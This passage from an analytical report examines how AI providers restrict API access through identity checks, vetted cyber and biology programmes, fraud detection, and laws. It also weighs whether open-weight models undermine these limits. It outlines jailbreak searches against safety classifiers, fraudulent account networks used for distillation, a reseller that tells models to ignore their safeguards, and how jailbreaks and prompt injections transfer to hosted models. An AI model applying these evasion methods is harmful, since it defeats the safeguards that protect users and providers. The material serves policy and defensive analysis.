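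A new account can even be worth more than it costs. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes an underground service that resells access to Anthropic's models. According to the service's advertisements, which researchers at the security company Okta analysed, it can sell cheaply because it collects free credits, such as a $100 bonus for accounts on Amazon Bedrock. Four such bonuses would have paid for the $330 search against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

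### What a new customer has to show

OpenAI requires little verification from ordinary customers. Its *What does phone verification look like?* explains that a customer needs a phone number to create a first API key, the password that a program uses to send requests, but needs no further check for later keys. The phone requirement slows down someone who wants thousands of accounts, but phone numbers are cheap to rent.

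Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer who wants to use certain models and features may have to photograph an original government ID and take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans and digital IDs, and accepts documents only from countries on its list. A business may also have to give its registration or tax number, which OpenAI can compare with official records.

Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so verifying 3,300 accounts would take 3,300 people's documents. The rule was looser in 2025, when one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days, according to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum. At about four organisations per person a year, verifying 3,300 accounts would have taken roughly 800 people's documents over a year.

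OpenAI's verification check protects only the models that require it. A customer who fails verification keeps whatever access they already had, so an attacker can still target the other models without a verified account.

Anthropic is introducing similar checks gradually. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says customers may be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine platform checks. Google has said less than the other two about checking who its API customers are.

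An identity check makes each additional account more expensive and lets the provider ban a person instead of an email address. The provider still doesn't learn what the person intends to do. The check also does little to stop short attacks, since someone who needs 20 calls can make them from one account in their own name. They might still hesitate, because the provider would know whom to report.

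### Approval for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic ask customers who want access to the most dangerous capabilities what work they do, as well as who they are. A request to find a way into a company's network looks much the same whether it comes from the company's own testers or from a criminal, so a classifier that sees only the request has to block both or neither. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its strongest security model, and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a wider release.

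OpenAI and Anthropic began with very different policies. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, and in October it opened three tiers to applicants. The table compares the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with those of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme.

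| Access | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | 2 days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | none |
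| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work similar to Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | none given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised tests and research on flaws | Businesses | none given |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Work with a specialised security model | Daybreak Red businesses with separate approval | none given |

Approved customers still face some safeguards. Anthropic forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and generally requires customers to let it keep their requests so it can check them for misuse. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on until both an administrator and the user switch to the reduced ones.

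Individuals get less from OpenAI than the table suggests. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. Anthropic's programme page lists Mythos 5.2 in every tier, including the one open to individuals, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted organisations, so it is unclear whether independent researchers can get access.

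Anthropic wants applicants for Red Team Access to provide evidence from a third party. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation, or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and proof of recent work, such as a client's reference. This evidence would be much harder for a criminal to fake than an email address, although anyone can buy a dormant company registered years ago.

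Approved accounts become targets for attackers, because someone who steals one doesn't need a jailbreak for the work its tier allows. These programmes therefore depend on how well customers protect their accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which, unlike a password, a thief cannot copy. OpenAI also accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

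Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them. The second rule matters more because, at 1,000 requests a minute, a thief could send ten million requests before a seven-day key expired.

Both companies also restrict what approved customers can pass on. OpenAI forbids them to resell access or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic can approve a security firm whose staff use the model and deliver a finished report, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products in which the firm's customers write their own prompts. Those customers would get the extra abilities without passing any check.

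### Approval for biology, and limited releases

OpenAI has two access programmes for biology. The first, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, gives vetted organisations access to its ordinary models for legitimate biological work. The second covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, it has a Discovery tier for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and a Research tier with more capable models. Organisations must pass a harder review to join the Research tier, but are then monitored less closely than those in the Discovery tier. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for similar customers.

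The terms suit an organisation of some size. Applicants for the first programme must confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who monitors access. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. They also agree to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses their login details in breach of the terms, which could include someone who stole them. A university's lawyers can assess that risk, but a start-up with three employees may not be able to afford the liability.

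Google does not appear to have a public programme like these for security or biology, but it does limit access to some releases. Only selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index in October 2026. Limiting access protects a model from strangers' automated searches for as long as the limits last. It also gives the company wide discretion, because outsiders usually can't see why it chose one applicant over another. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power, since two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

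### How people get around the rules

The most detailed public account of fraudulent access is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic relied on to identify the company |
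|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Details of requests that it traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Details of requests that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Technical traces, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access from large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic.

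An organised attacker could easily obtain the 3,300 accounts in the earlier example, which is about a sixth of the number in that one network. The comparison is imperfect because the distillation requests looked harmless individually, and each account lasted for an average of about 670 exchanges. A search that keeps raising flags would use up accounts faster.

Anthropic itself made the attribution to the three companies, in a post that also argues for export controls that would hurt them. The number of accounts is less open to a charge of bias, because Anthropic could count the accounts it found without knowing who was behind them, though the total leaves out any it missed.

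Anthropic also found useful evidence in account activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent their requests in coordinated bursts. A provider can look for such links among existing customers without asking honest ones for identification or anything else. But Anthropic caught only the MiniMax campaign before the resulting model came out, and it says that campaign adapted quickly, moving nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

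### Resale to people who want answers

Some resellers sell jailbroken answers to people without technical skill. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports on Kriminal, a chatbot marketed to criminals as having no guardrails. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the research behind that report, found that Kriminal had no model of its own. It forwarded customers' questions to commercial models with instructions to ignore their safeguards.

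The website's code lists Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, as the main supplier. The code is good evidence by itself, because it links to the page where xAI customers buy credit. The chatbot's own answer is weak evidence. When the researchers asked what it was, it said Grok 4, but the code lists versions of Grok 3, and ThreatDown itself calls such answers suggestive at most. SecureWorld still treats the code and the answer as two independent confirmations. The code also lists Claude, but doesn't show how Kriminal got access to it.

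Kriminal's paid plans cost $12.99 to $99 a month, which works out to 5 to 6.5 cents a message. At the top plan's rate, a search of 660,000 queries would cost about $36,000, more than a hundred times what it costs through an ordinary account. So a service like this is of little use for developing an attack, but it lets customers benefit from one that somebody else has already developed.

The scale is unclear because nobody has verified the figures on Kriminal's website, which listed more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users, or about eight messages per user.

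Identity checks only partly work against a service like Kriminal. xAI could check who held the account but not who was asking the questions, and Kriminal took cryptocurrency from its customers without asking who they were. ThreatDown points out that each supplier sees only its own part of the service. The web host sees traffic and the payment company sees a payment, so closing the service takes a separate complaint to each. But Kriminal has to send all its customers' questions through its own accounts, so a model provider that monitors accounts has a good chance of noticing the misuse.

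In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about a rise in attacks by AI agents since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This confirms that some attackers use resold access. Martin does not say how many, which matters because stricter account checks could affect the resellers but not the open-weight models.

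### The case against stricter checks

The burden falls first on people without a company behind them. In the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complains that their document passed the check but OpenAI still refused them, without giving a reason or allowing a second attempt. One post can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI's rules allow it. The company says nobody can manually override a verification result and that it won't give further details about a decision. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still can't complete verification.

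Rules based on country exclude many more people. A developer whose documents come from a country outside OpenAI's list cannot pass its identity check, whatever they want to build. Among academic labs, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to those at universities in the United States. The distillation campaigns suggest that such rules can fail to stop the people they are mainly meant to stop. Anthropic's ban on sales to China kept out law-abiding developers there, but three companies that could pay for proxies still collected millions of answers.

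Identity checks also raise privacy objections. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports users' fears about what will happen to their data, and the complaint about OpenAI's 2025 rule includes the risk that a verification company could be hacked or go bankrupt. Anthropic leaves the ID images with its contractor, Persona, and says it uses them only to confirm identity and meet legal duties, never to train models. Leaving the images with Persona limits how many copies exist, but any record that links customers' names to their questions could still be dangerous for people such as journalists or dissidents.

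A provider can reduce all these burdens by asking for ID only when it has reason to suspect an account. Suppose the provider in the previous section's example asked for ID when an account reached 100 flags, instead of closing the account. Most honest customers who reached that limit would lose a few minutes, and the attacker would need another person's ID after every 200 queries or so. People OpenAI's list excludes would still lose their accounts unless the provider offered them another way to prove who they are.

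### Researchers who attack models to test them

Much of what the public knows about automated attacks comes from outside researchers who ran them. Their work can look exactly like misuse, so a provider that gets better at finding and banning attackers will also ban more researchers.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed legal and technical protections for researchers who test models in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers and would not suspend their accounts. Because they worried that companies would otherwise choose their own critics, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair and transparent appeal after a suspension.

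Attackers can claim to be researchers. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and it has tightened its checks on all three. A safe harbour that didn't check such claims would attract the same fraudsters. Requiring university approval avoids this but excludes independent researchers, who have made some of the best-known discoveries in computer security.

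Identity checks could help providers distinguish a researcher's automated search for attacks from a stranger's. If the researcher has registered a name and a project, the provider can leave the account open while it reviews the flagged activity.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea, mostly for people they select. Anthropic and OpenAI exempted the UK AI Security Institute's accounts from bans, which made the $330 search possible. Anthropic also pays outsiders for jailbreaks, but its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement lets Anthropic control what participants can publish, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be free to report their findings independently. Defense Access is open to individual researchers, but it is meant for using Claude to find flaws in software, not for attacking Claude's own safeguards.

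The closest thing to a general safe harbour is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Companies that follow its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as following the company's procedure for reporting flaws, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. The companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the clause does not protect a researcher whom none of them selects.

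### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with disclosure. If a developer of the most advanced models has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses outsiders to test whether its safeguards work. Before releasing a new model, it also has to publish any general restrictions on the model's use. The law lets the developer choose the restrictions and the tests, and it does not require providers to check their customers' identities, limit their requests or monitor what they do.

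The law gives these promises some force, because a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that wrote identity checks into its framework would have to carry them out, but the penalty also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries after someone gains access to a model's weights, and harm caused when a catastrophic risk materializes. A provider that discovered someone had searched for and found a universal jailbreak apparently would not have to report it until someone used the jailbreak to cause such harm.

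New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Neither law appears to require developers to verify API customers or limit their accounts. The audits could still affect access policy if auditors check whether a company applies the restrictions it has published.

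The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to attack their own models to find weaknesses (adversarial testing) and to reduce the risks they find. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and for tests of how easily someone could get around them. A provider that tested only with old jailbreaks would have trouble meeting that standard.

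The Code is less demanding about access. Its examples of suitable measures include limiting an API to vetted users and monitoring or filtering inputs and outputs, but a company can choose other measures if they reduce the risk enough. The company must keep gathering evidence about a model's risks after release, but this duty is broader than watching individual accounts. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum number of queries or a minimum standard of identification for API customers.

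### When a government decides

The US federal government has affected access more directly than any of these laws. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

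These decisions affected customers whom the companies had already approved. Parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, lost access to Mythos 5, according to a Nextgov/FCW report cited by GovConWire. Anthropic later restored the model for a set of US organisations that the government had approved.

The US government also joins Anthropic in reviewing every application for Specialized Access, the company's highest security tier. Anthropic gives no target for how long a review takes. A European electricity company that wanted to test its own grid at that level would therefore depend on a review involving a foreign government.

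## Do freely downloadable models make limits on hosted models pointless?

Identity checks, rate limits and monitoring affect only people who use a provider's API, so someone who runs an open-weight model privately avoids them all. Critics of API restrictions conclude that people who want forbidden help can use an open-weight model instead of a hosted one, which is called *substitution*. They also conclude that someone who still wants to attack the hosted model can search for an attack using an open-weight model, unobserved, and then send the hosted model only the finished text, relying on transfer.

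The safeguards of open-weight models do little to prevent substitution. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor, but the finding fits AISI's experience. Substitution therefore depends mainly on whether the open-weight model is good enough for the job.

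### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available hosted model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

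Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its index for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models on 17 tests and separates tests with public questions from those with private ones. AISI tested the cyber ability of GLM-5.2 in summer 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers its successor, GLM-5.3.

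| What was measured | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, best US open-weight model | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |
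| Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the post's results suggest that open-weight models benefit more from this. An attacker's problem is more like a private question, so the longer gap on private questions may be the better guide.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, shows what a gap of a few months means in practice. It uses data from METR, a research group that rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. If this length doubles every *d* months for hosted models, and open-weight models are *g* months behind, hosted models can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

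$$2^{g/d}=2^{4.4/5.5}\approx 1.74.$$

When the best hosted model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can handle one of about seven hours. That gap would hardly matter to someone who wants a single answer or a short program, but it might matter to someone attacking a company's network. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

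Hosted models have also been first to gain the cyber abilities that worry governments most. According to Fasano and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. GLM-5.3, released in August, can also do this, though not necessarily as well. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI warns that its own results don't cover other abilities, so they can't show how far open-weight models trail on biological weapons, for which providers have built some of their strongest classifiers.

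According to Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 reached its score in June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed that score by 4 November. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, but after at most five months, someone who needed only that general level of ability could download an equally capable model for free. The hosted model's lead probably lasted longer on dangerous subjects than the scores suggest. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index, scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, with a weaker model taking over some requests. Someone who got past the safeguards would get the stronger model's answers to every request.

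### What it costs to run one

Running a large model costs money even if downloading it is free. Most users rent access from a company that hosts it, often for much less than a leading closed model costs. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Hosted model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
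| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

A company that hosts an open-weight model could monitor its customers too, but this only helps if it notices the misuse. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox, and no host stopped them or refused a request. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say it otherwise looked just like a real attack.

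An attacker who wants complete privacy needs hardware that can run a downloaded model. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model, at 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 1,100 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. It would fit on a server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each. At an illustrative rental price of $4 per chip per hour, the server costs $32 an hour, or about $1,500 for two days. A criminal group could afford that, though a curious teenager could not, and the group would not risk a ban.

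The Firefox experiment cost a similar amount. GLM-5.3 attacked each of six new Firefox versions for about $1,000 in at most 48 hours. It built a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it. As with the search against Anthropic's classifiers, the cost of a successful run excludes preparation, which accounted for most of the more than $100,000 the team spent. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the team spent about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues are not much reassured by that failure, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

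### Is a delay of several months worth having?

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, because people who defend computer systems can use the best hosted models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic used its lead this way by giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived four to five months after the announcement.

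Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix reaches users, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox began with fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The most recent attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the team reported it. A head start is therefore worth more if companies deliver their fixes quickly. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days for its attacks.

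Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that withholding hosted models makes the public less safe. Defenders far outnumber attackers, so a restriction keeps the best tools from many people who would use them well. Attackers can instead take an open-weight model that is only a few months behind, remove its safety training and train it further for their purpose. Saxe also expects attackers to avoid hosted models, where specialist teams monitor and block them.

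That last prediction is doubtful. The attackers who split their operation across Claude Code sessions chose a monitored model, and others buy access from illegal resellers. Those buyers presumably get something from the hosted model that a free download doesn't offer. But known cases can't show which kind of model attackers use more, because providers can detect misuse of the models they host but can't see what people do with private copies.

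Saxe wants hosted models to have monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response, but he objects to keeping their cyber abilities from ordinary customers. His argument therefore weighs against strict approval programmes much more than against rate limits or counts of flags.

The value of a delay also depends on how much harm an early release would do. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals "would be an actual disaster". More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, Lambert saw little public evidence of such harm. He argued that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without abruptly changing the level of risk. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. To exploit the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal still has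 to get people to visit a malicious page.

After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. The disclosures don't show whether he was right, because defenders find and report flaws too. Even if he is right that an open Mythos would only have sped up attacks, defenders would have faced them months earlier, with fewer flaws fixed.

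Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, replies in the same article that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week. If Papadatos is right, slow-moving organisations most need the delay that limits on hosted models provide, but are the least likely to use it well.

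### Searching where no provider is watching

Transfer is the more direct threat to API limits because it lets an attacker skip most of the calls to the target model that those limits restrict. In the 2023 experiments by Zou's team, attack text developed on the open-weight model Vicuna often worked on OpenAI's models but rarely on Claude. The team suggested this was because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers and so resembled OpenAI's models more closely.

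If that explanation is right, the distillation that Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of may also make attacks transfer more easily. A model trained on Claude's answers could be a better stand-in for Claude than Vicuna was, though this is conjecture.

The summary of CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The guest, Matt Fredrikson, co-founded the security company Gray Swan and was one of Zou's co-authors. The description fits their 2023 attack, so the summary is weak evidence that the method still works on the best hosted models.

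Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that attacks developed on downloadable models have become harder to transfer to hosted ones, although the evidence is indirect. The 2023 attack added gibberish to a request. Google's random-token prompt injections hardly ever worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the attacking software could use the target's own probabilities. Similar text developed on a different model would probably do no better.

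Readable text may transfer more easily. The prompts that Microsoft's agent found carried over to models it had not attacked. The agent developed them on hosted models, however, so this isn't evidence of how well prompts developed on an open-weight model would transfer. But even their 8.5% success rate on GPT-5.2 means an attacker would need only about twelve calls per success, too few calls for a rate limit to matter.

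Safety classifiers make it harder to transfer attacks from downloadable models to hosted ones, because attackers can't download the classifiers. The search that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers relied on 660,000 verdicts from the real system. An attacker could build an imitation classifier and search against that, but the resulting text would still have to get past both the real classifier and the hosted model's own training. If it had an independent 30% chance of passing each, it would pass both only 9% of the time.

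An attacker can also practice on open-weight models. The CyberScoop episode covers training AI attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. An attacker could do this training privately, then use the trained model against a hosted one and have it adapt to the hosted model's answers. The provider would see only the last few attempts, and the best adaptive attacks already need only a few.

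### Prompt injection

An attacker using prompt injection can't switch to a freely downloadable model, because the attacker doesn't choose which model the victim uses. Someone who wants to steal a victim's email through an assistant has to plant text that manipulates the assistant with access to that email. If that assistant runs on Gemini, the text must work on Gemini.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
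|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model | The attacker | The victim, or the company whose product they use |
| Can an open-weight model replace the target? | Yes, if it is good enough | No |
| Can the attacker search on an open-weight model? | Yes, if the text transfers | Yes, if the text transfers and suits the victim's situation |

The months-long lag between hosted and open-weight models therefore matters much less for prompt injection. Limiting access to a hosted model can still protect its users from these attacks after an open-weight model has caught up.

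An attacker could still get around the limit by developing attacks on a downloadable model and using them on the hosted one, but would have less information about the target. Training loss leaked by one Gemini model helped much less in attacks on other Gemini models than in attacks on that model. Another company's open-weight model would probably help even less, although Google's open-weight Gemma models might be closer to Gemini.

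Attackers who want better results have to test their text on the target. Google's answers-only attack needed thousands of queries to do this. An outsider would have to send such queries through an account, so the provider has a chance to notice them before there is a victim. That chance is small if the account can send 1,000 queries a minute. Attackers can also use an open-weight model to write the text, so the provider sees only the tests.

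API limits offer no protection if the victim's assistant runs on an open-weight model, because an attacker who knows which model it is can download it, calculate the exact loss and test as many versions of the planted text as they like. If the victim has trained its copy further, the downloaded model is no longer identical, but it is still a much closer match than the attacker would have for a hosted model. Businesses still have good reasons to choose open-weight models, and AISI lists privacy, the freedom to adapt the model, and the assurance that no provider can change or withdraw it.
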